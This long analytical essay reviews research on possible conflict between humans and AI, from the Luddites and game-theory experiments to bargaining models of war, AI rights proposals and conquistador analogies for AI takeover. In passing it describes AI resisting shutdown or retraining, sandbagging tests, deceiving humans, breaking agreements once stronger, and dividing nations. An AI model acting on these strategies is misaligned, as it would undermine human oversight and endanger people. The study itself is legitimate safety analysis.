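In 1811 knitters around Nottingham in England began breaking into workshops at night to smash stocking frames. They said they were following a General Ludd, who probably never existed. The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old by then, and the knitters earned their living with it. They objected to employers who paid less than the customary rate, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old terms.

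The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal and few workers could vote, so destroying an employer's property was one of the few ways to put pressure on him. The knitters broke about a thousand frames in the first year, and some employers raised wages. Their leaders also asked Parliament to regulate the trade. A bill passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

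The movement took a different form in Yorkshire, where skilled workers called croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand. Shearing frames could do this with far fewer people, so the croppers wanted to get rid of the machines. In April 1812, more than a hundred men attacked a mill at Rawfolds, where armed defenders fatally wounded two of the attackers. Later that month, croppers shot and killed a mill owner named William Horsfall.

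The government sent about 12,000 troops to the troubled districts and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The unrest had already begun to fade as overseas trade recovered, though it returned briefly during the slump of 1816. The machines stayed, and according to a petition of 1817, about a third of Yorkshire's 3,378 shearmen were out of work and many more worked only part-time.

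The knitters won something because their employers still needed them. The croppers had less to bargain with because machines eliminated most of their work. People whose jobs AI could do completely would be in the croppers' position, unable to bargain by threatening to strike. But unlike the croppers, they could vote. The ballot measures of 2026 suggest that people with a peaceful way to stop a project will mostly use it.

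The Luddites also broke machines to change what human employers did, and the machines themselves made no decisions. If AI systems owned property and ran their own businesses, as Goldstein imagines, there might be no human employer to influence. Workers who attacked an AI system would be attacking the party they wanted to bargain with, and it could fight back.

### How people treat machines

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), the philosopher Jurgis Karpus and his colleagues tested whether people would cheat a cooperative AI. About 2,000 people took part in nine online experiments. Each participant played a short game for money with a stranger, whom the researchers described as either a person or an AI.

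One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. The two earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns the most by cheating a partner who cooperates. About half the players cooperated when they thought their partner was a person, compared with a little over a third when they thought it was an AI.

People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, so mistrust does not explain the difference. The researchers also used a game called stag hunt, in which only mistrust gives a player a reason to hold back, because nobody can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. In that game, people cooperated with AI about as readily as with humans. They treated AI worse mainly when they could gain by exploiting its cooperation.

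These players may have been sensible, since a computer program does not need money and taking a few coins from it does not obviously hurt anyone. But some people mistreat machines even when they think the machine notices. Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues interviewed 23 children who had kicked, hit or insulted a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Most of the children saw the robot as more like a person than a machine, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

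How readily people exploit AI also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) compared Japan and the United States using the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then share the gains or keep them. Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, while Japanese players treated both about the same. Americans felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas Japanese players felt much the same about exploiting either.

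One popular explanation is that Japanese religious tradition holds that objects can have spirits. Comparing two countries cannot test this, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that all humans are bound to treat AI worse than they treat each other.

Cheating a program out of a small sum is also very different from attacking it. Few people would risk their lives to exploit AI, and someone who profits from a helpful machine has a reason to keep it running. The experiments are more worrying if AI systems develop their own interests and the power to defend them. Humans could then provoke a conflict without hating AI, by exploiting it in ways they would be ashamed to exploit a person.

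### Blaming AI for lost work

Goldstein suggests two ways humans could become deliberately hostile to AI. People who lost their jobs could make it a scapegoat, and humans in general could come to see it as an out-group, a group of outsiders they distrust or dislike.

People have often turned on outsiders in hard times. The economists Robert Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama compared 1,366 persecutions of Jews in European cities between 1100 and 1800 with estimates of past temperatures. Over a typical five-year period, the chance that a city would attack or expel its Jews was about 2%. After unusually cold growing seasons, which damaged the harvest, it rose to 3% or slightly more. The connection weakened over time, which the economists attribute to stronger states and better markets for food.

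Europe's Jews had not caused the bad harvests, but AI could cause people to lose their jobs, which could make the anger stronger and easier for politicians to justify. But people do not always blame technology when it threatens their jobs. The political scientist Nicole Wu found in American survey data from 2016 that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade and favour limits on immigration. They may have blamed foreigners for losses that were partly due to technology. Immigrants might also be a more useful scapegoat for politicians than AI, because many voters already resent them.

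AI companies and the officials who help them are also easier to blame than software. In an earlier brief, The Soufan Center (2026) found that anger over data centres outside the United States was directed mainly at elected officials. As long as humans own AI and decide where to use it, the people who lose their jobs will have human opponents they can identify and find. AI would be a more natural target if it made those decisions itself.

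### AI as an out-group

The Bristol schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments favoured their own group even though the researchers had formed the groups at random. Humans and machines differ much more obviously than those groups did. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada found that people in Japan and the United States sorted humans and machines into "us" and "them", and cooperated less with machines as a result.

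But the bias was easy to weaken. It shrank when the machine had a virtual face that matched the participant's own ethnicity. It also disappeared when a machine with a foreign face looked pleased about cooperating, though not when it looked pleased about exploiting the player. People seem to consider whether a machine is on their side as well as what it is made of. A superintelligence could use this to reassure or deceive them.

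Seeing someone as an outsider also rarely leads to violence. Ethnic wars usually need leaders, organisations and some history of fear or injury as well. Humans and AI systems have little such history so far, though an accident that killed many people could quickly create one.

More than a billion people now use AI, many of them every day, and some have become fond of it. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested, some of them grieving, that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. People who are fond of AI are unlikely to support a war against all of it, and some might defend it.

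However, using something is weaker evidence of goodwill than feeling affection for it. The Nottingham knitters worked at stocking frames every day and still smashed the frames of employers who cheated them. Many people who drive to work would fight a plan to build a motorway past their house. People can likewise rely on a chatbot and still resent the companies that make it, or fear what it may become. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

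Humanity as a whole seems unlikely to turn on AI while so many people welcome it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous. Most of the reported violence has taken place in those last two regions, though English-language news may miss attacks elsewhere.

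### Would plenty remove the grievance?

Abundance should settle many of today's disputes with the AI industry. If electricity and clean water cost almost nothing, few people would protest about their bills. Someone who lost a job but could still live comfortably would also have much less reason to smash the machine that replaced them.

England's Swing riots of 1830 support this. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots were much more likely in parishes where farmers had adopted the machines. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other jobs, and stronger where enclosure of common land had already made them poorer.

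A job also gives people standing, which an income from AI would not automatically replace. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though little else about their lives changed. They were no longer expected to work, which suggests that unemployment hurts partly because others look down on it. Andrew Clark similarly found in British data that unemployment hurt men less when more of the people around them were also out of work.

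If that is right, the loss of standing could be worst during the transition, when only some people have lost their jobs. Once hardly anyone worked, being without a job would carry little shame. Doctors, programmers and others who took great pride in their skills might still resent the change, and such people are often good at organising. But if they had comfortable incomes, they would have a lot to lose by joining a rebellion.

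Control is a harder problem. In Pew Research Center surveys, more than half of Americans have said they want more control over how AI is used in their lives. Some of the campaigners in Italy complained that companies were building data centres faster than the public could be consulted, a problem that cheaper electricity would not solve. People can accept decisions they dislike if they have a fair chance of reversing them at the next election. If AI systems or their owners made the important decisions and voters could not remove them, peaceful opponents could no longer rely on elections, which served them so well in November 2026.

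People might still fear extinction as they get richer. Someone who believes that AI will one day kill everyone has no reason to feel safer when it makes them rich, and may see the wealth as proof of how powerful it has become. Years of safe experience with AI could calm such fears, but only if people could tell a trustworthy AI from one waiting for a chance to attack.

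## Could a dispute between humans and AI be settled without war?

Even if people came to resent or fear AI, the two sides might settle their disputes peacefully. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to such disputes and concludes that war is a serious risk, because much of what helps human enemies settle would be missing.

Goldstein assumes that the AI has goals that conflict with human ones, can anticipate what people will do, and has roughly human-level power. He thinks conflicting goals are likely because an AI learns its goals in training, and may learn slightly different ones from those its developers intended. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more money, computing power and freedom, all of which humans want to control. The AI side could be one system, many copies of it, or an alliance of different AIs. He treats each side as a single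 rational party, and argues that war could break out even if neither made a mistake.

### Guessing who would win

Generals can judge a human enemy by its past wars and the number of its tanks, but they would know much less about an AI. Developers measure AI with tests, but nobody can convert the scores into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over control of computer networks, which has few precedents. Germ weapons would not hurt software, and AI might decide in a fraction of a second what takes a human staff a day. AI also tends to behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training, and researchers only partly understand how it reaches decisions.

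Uncertainty about who would win need not prevent a settlement if both sides estimate the same odds. But Goldstein expects humans and AI to weigh evidence differently, and he thinks many people will assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Suppose humans are certain they would win, and war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. They will demand at least 80% of it, leaving the AI at most 20%, which it will accept only if it thinks its chance of winning is 25% or less.

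A very capable AI might be good at predicting how a war with humans would end, since it could study centuries of writing about how they fight. But it could not easily convince them that its prediction was right without revealing its plans, a problem Japan also faced with Russia in 1904.

Goldstein recommends better tests, war games, more research into how AI systems work inside, and AI that analyses evidence much as people do. These measures are fairly cheap, but an AI that expected humans to use the results against it would have a reason to do badly on the tests. Making AI reason more like people could also make it less useful.

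### A rival that keeps improving

Humans would be bargaining with a side that kept getting stronger. Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more data and computing power, which encourages companies to keep spending, though some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI could also speed up its own progress by helping to design better AI.

In the earlier preventive war example, one side's chance of victory fell from 70% to 30% after a year. Suppose humans were that side and their chance fell to 5% instead of 30%. Over ten years, fighting immediately would be worth 5.6 times the good's yearly value to humans, while peace would be worth at most 1.36 times that value. Humans would therefore have a motive to strike first, and an AI that foresaw this might strike before they did.

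Growth could change the result. If peace also allowed AI to make the good twenty times larger after the first year, humans' 4% share would be worth 0.8 of the original good each year. Peace would then be worth up to 8.2, and humans would do better to wait, as long as a war would make them miss that growth.

Some agreements would shift power between the two sides. Before the war of 1967, neither Israel nor Syria could safely leave the Golan Heights to the other, because the high ground gave its holder a military advantage. (The paper names Lebanon, but the heights were Syrian.) Goldstein thinks a deal over an off-switch would have the same problem. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a fight without the switch but only a 5% chance with it. Humans could offer it 40% of the disputed good, as much as it could expect from fighting, if it accepted the switch. Once they had the switch, they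 could cut its share to 4%, so the AI would refuse. An agreement to let AI improve itself would favour the AI, since each improvement would help it to demand more.

Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. These limits would directly address the cause of the power shift, but they would delay the medicines and wealth that people want from AI, and every country able to build advanced AI would have to comply. An AI already strong enough to bargain would also oppose them, so humans would find it much easier to impose them before AI reaches that point.

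### Where would the fighting stop?

Even enemies at war often hold back. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s without attacking each other's homeland. The economist Thomas Schelling explained such restraint with focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. If people must choose the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline, a border or the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs can serve as a focal point.

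Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, one of the games people played with AI in the experiments described earlier. The table gives his numbers, where higher is better.

| | AI fights a total war | AI limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1 for each | Humans 0.3, AI 0 |
| **Humans limit the war** | Humans 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 for each |

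Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that expects total war does better by fighting one too. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it. If that chance is 60%, limiting the war is worth 0.24 on average and total war 0.22. At 40%, limiting it is worth 0.16 and total war 0.18, so a small change in trust could change how many people die.

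Focal points help create that trust, and they usually work because both sides have similar things to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own. But AI might have no cities or territory, and it might have no civilians either, since any copy might be able to fight. Its data centres might be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people both sides wanted to spare.

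AI would still have things to lose, such as chips, power supplies and stored copies of itself. Goldstein borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that nuclear powers publish lists of what they would destroy in return for each city they lost. Humans could likewise announce which computing cluster they would destroy for each city an AI destroyed. Developers could also keep military AI separate from civilian AI, or give AI physical bodies that ordinary weapons could harm.

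A bolder proposal is to give AI a territory of its own, perhaps in Antarctica. Its border would give both sides an obvious place to stop, but the territory could become a base that humans could not inspect. If it were in Antarctica, governments would also have to rewrite the Antarctic Treaty.

Goldstein also suggests bringing AI into democratic politics, or helping it form a democratic state, because democracies rarely fight each other. But that evidence comes entirely from democracies with human voters, and AIs, unlike humans, could copy themselves before an election. He also proposes building AIs that think in very different ways from one another, so that they would struggle to unite against humans. But AIs that could not coordinate an attack might also coordinate too poorly to keep a treaty.

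### Giving AI something to lose

Trade could give both sides a reason to avoid war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. These rights are meant to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Under current law, AI is the property of whoever makes it. If an AI shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI would then lose any chance of achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein show this situation in another table.

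| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 for each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 for each |

An attack here means any attempt to stop the other side for good, including switching an AI off or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game in which people cheated cooperative AI partners.

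Protecting AI from deletion might not be enough to prevent war. Suppose the law made humans leave an obedient AI 1,500 of the 5,000 they could otherwise take. The AI would rather obey than fight, because fighting would get it only 1,000. Humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that cost them money.

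A contract can benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce many such small deals, but they could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would exist afterward to hear the case. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001 units, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

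This calculation overstates how easy peace would be. In the model, a side that attacks gives up everything it has gained from trade, but a victorious AI might keep those gains and take the spoils as well. Then only the prospect of future trade would deter it, and an AI that expected fewer than 1,667 more trades would gain more by attacking.

The calculation also assumes that distant gains are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to a side than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For the series to be worth more than an attack, the discount must be below 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, a side would have to value next year's gains at about 80% or more of this year's, which a patient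 AI might easily do.

Even then, peace would not be certain, because the game becomes another stag hunt. If a future of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, while they could still make AI work without pay, since giving up that advantage would be a believable sign of good faith.

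### What could humans sell?

Trade has sometimes protected people from their neighbours. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. Jha argued that Muslim merchants in medieval ports had overseas connections that their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor steal. In an experiment he ran with Moses Shayo, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace.

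But being useful does not always keep people safe. Portugal's Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, even though this damaged the country's trade. Humans would need to offer AI something valuable that it could not take or replace.

People could offer AI their labour, even if AI did every job better. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may be faster at tax returns than her accountant. If a return would take her half an hour, she gives up $500 by doing it herself, so she gains by paying the accountant $300. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in tax returns. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its machines, so it could use the chips for more valuable work. If it were short of energy instead, people would be using up what it needed most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the power supply and let people starve.

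A rough calculation shows how hard it could be for people to earn a living. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that land could supply around 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run ten or more of today's most powerful AI chips. If land were scarce, a person's work would have to be worth more to the AI than everything those chips could do.

### Would rights help AI to win?

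An AI that could earn money could buy chips, weapons and political influence, so the rights meant to prevent war might speed up the power shift that causes it. Salib and Goldstein admit that this could turn an AI that humans had some chance of defeating into one they could not. They reply that without rights, such an AI would have attacked anyway, so at worst the rights would postpone the war. They think rights would add little danger from weak AIs and would make no difference to an AI that was already overwhelmingly strong.

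This reply depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma being an accurate model. If humans could control moderately powerful AIs for years by watching them closely, war would not be certain even if AIs had no rights, and letting AIs grow rich would add a danger. The claim about weak AIs is also partly true by definition, because Salib and Goldstein count an AI as weak only if extra resources would not make it a serious threat.

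They would attach duties to the rights. AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight, buy weapons or political influence, or hide what it used its computing power for. It would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. The size of a fine would depend on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone. Fines could deter an AI with property because it would have something to lose, unlike a doomed AI, which threats could not deter.

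Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to make an attack riskier for AI. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if AI tried to take over, because humans can live without such chips more easily than AI can. But an AI strong enough to bargain would resist these measures, for the reasons Goldstein gives in his own paper, so humans would have to put them in place before AI became that strong.

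### Barnett and Dai on law and property

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who studies the economics of AI, made a broader case for peace in an online exchange. He was responding to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence would not leave humans even the sunlight that falls on the Earth, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. He compared this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, the same fraction of his fortune. The man could easily spare the money, but he does not give it to everyone who asks.

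Barnett answered that workers regularly get more than $77 from billionaires by trading with them. Some countries have little or no army, yet stronger neighbours leave them alone. He thought this was because war usually costs more than trade, and had little to do with generosity. AIs would start out under existing laws and could get rich by using them. Later, powerful AIs might enforce the law on each other. An AI that helped to rob humans would set a precedent that others could use against it.

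Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, replied that AIs would still end up doing all the productive work while humans lived on investments or taxes. The AIs could then gain by agreeing with each other to cut humans off, and he expected superintelligences to be good at reaching such agreements. He also thought AIs would become less afraid of setting a precedent by robbing humans. Once technology had stopped advancing, they might be able to foresee any later upheaval and know whether the robbery would ever harm them.

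Barnett doubted that all AIs would unite against humans. They would vary widely in ability because the cleverest systems cost more to run, and some might be no cleverer than people. AIs that wanted to rob the unproductive might therefore separate workers from owners, which would put some AIs on the losing side. Quadrillions of AIs might also find it very difficult to coordinate.

Retired people show that a group can keep its property without working. But most workers have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them reasons to protect retirees' property that AIs would not have for protecting humans' property. Barnett's argument is strongest while there are many AIs with different goals and none can be sure of staying strong. If one AI or a stable alliance held nearly all the power, it would have little reason to worry about the precedent set by taking human property.

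### A tyrant that needs its subjects

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes a greedy AI that cares nothing for human welfare and argues that it might still leave people something, even if no law could restrain it. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared a ruler to a bandit who settles down and takes only part of what his victims produce so they will keep producing.

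Suppose an AI could take 100 units from humans this year, but they would then produce so little that it could take only 10 in each later year. If it taxed them instead, it could take 40 every year. An AI that valued a unit of income next year at more than two-thirds of a unit this year would choose the tax. Thompson expects AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI to care only about the near future could therefore backfire, though such an AI might be less interested in seizing power.

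Competition could also restrain the AI. If people could escape to a rival's territory, their own AI would take less so that they would stay. Even an AI with only one chance to rob them could not steal goods that did not exist yet, so people could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on until it paid in advance. According to Thompson, an AI would take everything only if it were impatient and humans could neither punish it nor escape it.

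The AI might leave humans very little. Thompson accepts that it could enslave people, and says it would then feed and care for them as far as this increased their output. Human slave owners have not always done so. In 1835 about 900 Māori, some with guns, invaded the Chatham Islands near New Zealand, where the roughly 1,700 Moriori had a tradition of renouncing killing. The Moriori met and decided not to fight. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 were still alive.

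A patient AI might also prefer to replace humans. If it could seize their land and use machines to get 60 units a year from it, it would get 100 at once and 60 a year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from taxing people. Greater patience would widen the difference. Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why human output would stay valuable, but that advantage might be worth less than the land.

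He also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human goods but harms people as a side effect of its activities, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. If it needed nothing they had, they would probably have no way to pay it.

### When one side has nothing to fear

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no need to bargain with humans. They expect its goals to be strange, because nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers want. Humans would not be its most efficient workers or trading partners. It would also have a reason not to leave them alone, since they might build a rival superintelligence. They could die simply because it used the Earth for something else.

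Comparative advantage shows that two sides can gain by trading instead of ignoring each other, but the stronger side might gain more by taking everything. Trade also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's labour will earn enough to support it. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull a plough, but their work no longer paid for their feed. Humans, unlike horses, can own land and vote, so the comparison applies mainly to workers who have nothing but their labour.

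Cases in which one human group became much stronger than another are a better test. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney studied relations between white settlers and Native Americans and found that settlers often bought land by treaty in the early years, when fighting was dangerous and settlers had to do it themselves. In the nineteenth century, battles became more common as the balance of force shifted toward the settlers and a standing army took over the fighting. Property rights and a long history of trade did not protect Native Americans once settlers could take their land with little risk to themselves.

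The bargaining model gives the same result. An AI will not accept a share smaller than its chance of winning minus its own losses from fighting, with those losses measured as a fraction of what is in dispute. Humans can keep at most the remainder.

| Balance of power | AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | 60% | 20% | 60% |
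| AI much stronger | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| AI overwhelming | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In theory, a deal is always possible, because humans would accept almost anything to avoid extinction. But an AI with overwhelming power would gain almost nothing from one. If guarding humans, or even negotiating with them, used up more than 0.2% of what was in dispute, the AI would do better to get rid of them. That would no more be a war than people stepping on ant-hills is, and Goldstein's analysis would no longer apply.

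Salib and Goldstein also accept that cooperation would break down if AI became arbitrarily powerful, though they think this would take an extraordinarily powerful AI. It would have to win quickly and with few losses, before humans could destroy what it wanted, and then manage without their help.

A new superintelligence would probably depend on humans at first. Its chips would come from human factories and its electricity from power stations that people maintained. Until robots could replace those people, a war would be dangerous and damaging for it, so a deal could suit both sides. But it would have a strong incentive to accept generous terms, wait until it was stronger and then break them. Humans could rely on its promise only if they kept some way to hurt it, or could examine its goals well enough to know that it would keep its word.

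If the AI no longer needed or feared humans, their survival would depend on what it wanted. Even a slight wish to keep them alive might be enough once it could use the resources of other planets and stars, because the Earth would then be a very small share of what was available. But it would also have to spare the Earth earlier, when the planet's land and energy were almost all it had. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources equally and had no concern for humans would take the Earth however small a share it was. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a little concern to save humanity, because an AI that cared about people in some way might still not want them to be alive, free and happy.

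## Would a powerful AI unite humans or divide them?

If an AI endangered everyone, people might stop fighting each other and fight it instead. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled that Reagan had asked him at their first summit whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked, and that he had said yes.

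A powerful AI could divide humans by promising one country help against another. Past conquerors have often beaten much larger populations this way.

### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, while the Aztec empire had several million people. By the final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives these figures in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, where he treats such conquests as precedents for an AI takeover.

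Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had fought for decades and cut off from salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans also fought Cortés when he first arrived, but after seeing what his men could do, they decided he would be more useful as an ally against the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo's other two cases are similar. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, found it in the middle of a civil war, and ruled at first through captive or puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean with help from their rulers' local rivals. The conquerors were divided too, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

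Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI takeover might therefore look more like humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers than like humans fighting robots. If the humans with AI advisers won, the advisers might by then be the real rulers.

### What historians would correct

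The conquistadors had plenty of failures, which weakens Kokotajlo's argument that the successes he cites can't be flukes because there weren't many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander Cortés had defeated, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, so spices kept reaching Egypt through the Red Sea. An AI that tried what these men did might fail too, although one that could copy itself might get more than one attempt.

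Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, the new emperor, after about 80 days on the throne. Kokotajlo replies that it killed Cortés's allies as well, and that Afonso won without help from disease. He admits that epidemics may explain how the Spaniards later managed to dominate their own allies. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading some history books, he says his overall opinion has not changed. Even if he is right about disease, two of the three conquests he discusses took place in societies that were already in turmoil, which is a reason to worry most about AI during a war or a pandemic.

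Spanish accounts make Cortés look more in charge than he was. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, points out that the conquerors' letters and memoirs presented a brutal conquest as a just war. Soldiers who hoped for rewards from the king also had little reason to share the credit. The historian Matthew Restall argues that native leaders were using the Spaniards to fight a war of their own. For example, the Tlaxcalans probably encouraged Cortés to attack Cholula because that neighbouring city had recently switched its allegiance to the Aztecs.

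In return for their help, the Tlaxcalans kept their own town government and some privileges under Spanish rule, which many other peoples did not. But epidemics killed most of them within a century, and they could not resist Spanish rule as they had resisted the Aztecs. In the bargaining model, this is a commitment problem, because nobody could make the Spaniards keep their promises once the Aztecs were gone. People who accepted an AI's help against a human enemy would face the same problem, though modern governments and the AI could both learn from this history.

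### The company that conquered India

Indian rulers had much longer to recognise the danger from the East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army. In 1757 the Company won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey, largely because Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, held back his troops in return for the throne. The Company removed him three years later.

In 1780 three of the strongest Indian powers, the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad, allied against the Company, and Mysore destroyed a Company force that September. The British governor-general, Warren Hastings, then broke up the alliance by returning a disputed district to Hyderabad and making a separate peace with the Marathas in 1782. By 1790 both were helping the Company fight Mysore. The Company later turned its army, which was overwhelmingly Indian, on the Marathas, and after 1818 no state in most of India could challenge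 it.

Each ruler who dealt with the Company had a sensible reason, since it could supply money, trained troops or protection from a neighbour. AI could be even more useful to rival governments, which would make it harder for them to give up.

### The Greeks who united

When King Xerxes of Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, Athens and Sparta put aside their rivalry and fought him together. They won at sea off Salamis and the next year on land at Plataea. Their victory monument names 31 Greek states that joined the fight, but several hundred others did not. Argos stayed out because it hated Sparta, and Thebes ended up fighting for the Persians.

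So a common enemy united only some people, and not for long. Athens and Sparta were fighting each other within about twenty years. In the war that began in 431 BC, Sparta eventually beat Athens with a fleet that Persia had paid for.

Thirty-one Greek states were enough to stop Xerxes, even though Thebes and others sided with him. A coalition against a hostile AI might not need every country either, as long as its members controlled the chip factories and power stations the AI depended on. But if one country sheltered the AI, it might copy itself from there to other countries, so a single defector could do far more damage than Thebes did.

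### How often do rivals combine?

A few famous cases can support almost any conclusion. Many scholars of international relations have believed that states generally join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them all. They based this idea, called the balance of power, mostly on modern Europe, where coalitions eventually defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon.

William Wohlforth and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, looked for the same pattern in eight other international systems, which together covered more than 2,000 years and ranged from ancient Assyria to East Asia before 1900. They found no general tendency towards balance. States often tried to resist a rising power but often failed, and one state came to dominate.

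The state of Qin, for example, conquered its last six rivals in China one after another between 230 and 221 BC. These rivals had formed alliances against Qin, but they also fought each other for land, and Qin bribed their ministers. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin destroyed the other five.

Wohlforth and colleagues trace such failures partly to free riding, which means leaving a shared effort to others. Suppose a conqueror threatens ten states, and its victory would do each of them 50 units of harm. They can stop it if at least eight of them fight, but fighting does each participant 10 units of harm. All ten would be better off if they fought together, but one state's decision changes the outcome only if exactly seven others fight. If a state puts the chance of that at 10%, fighting would prevent 5 units of harm to it on average and cause it 10, so it stays out. The conqueror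 can also win by buying off just three states.

States also misjudged which neighbour was the real threat, and their own nobles or officials often blocked the reforms needed to copy a stronger rival's army. Both obstacles could recur with AI. Governments would disagree about whether an AI was itself dangerous or just had an owner they disliked, and the companies that profited from it would oppose restrictions. Conquerors tended to stop only where they could no longer govern what they had taken, and an AI that could run an administration cheaply might not reach that limit.

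Europe's record is better, at least against land powers. Jack Levy and William Thompson found that great powers tended to ally against the strongest land power in Europe when it became unusually dominant. In a later study, they found no such tendency against the leading sea power, which threatened its neighbours' territory less and often offered valuable trade. Britain and later the United States benefited from this. An AI that grew rich by trading might provoke as little opposition as they did, at least until it was too strong to stop.

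All these conquerors were human, and the people they defeated could usually expect to survive under their rule. If people believed that an AI would kill everyone, they would have much less reason to stand aside.

### Does thinking about robots reduce prejudice?

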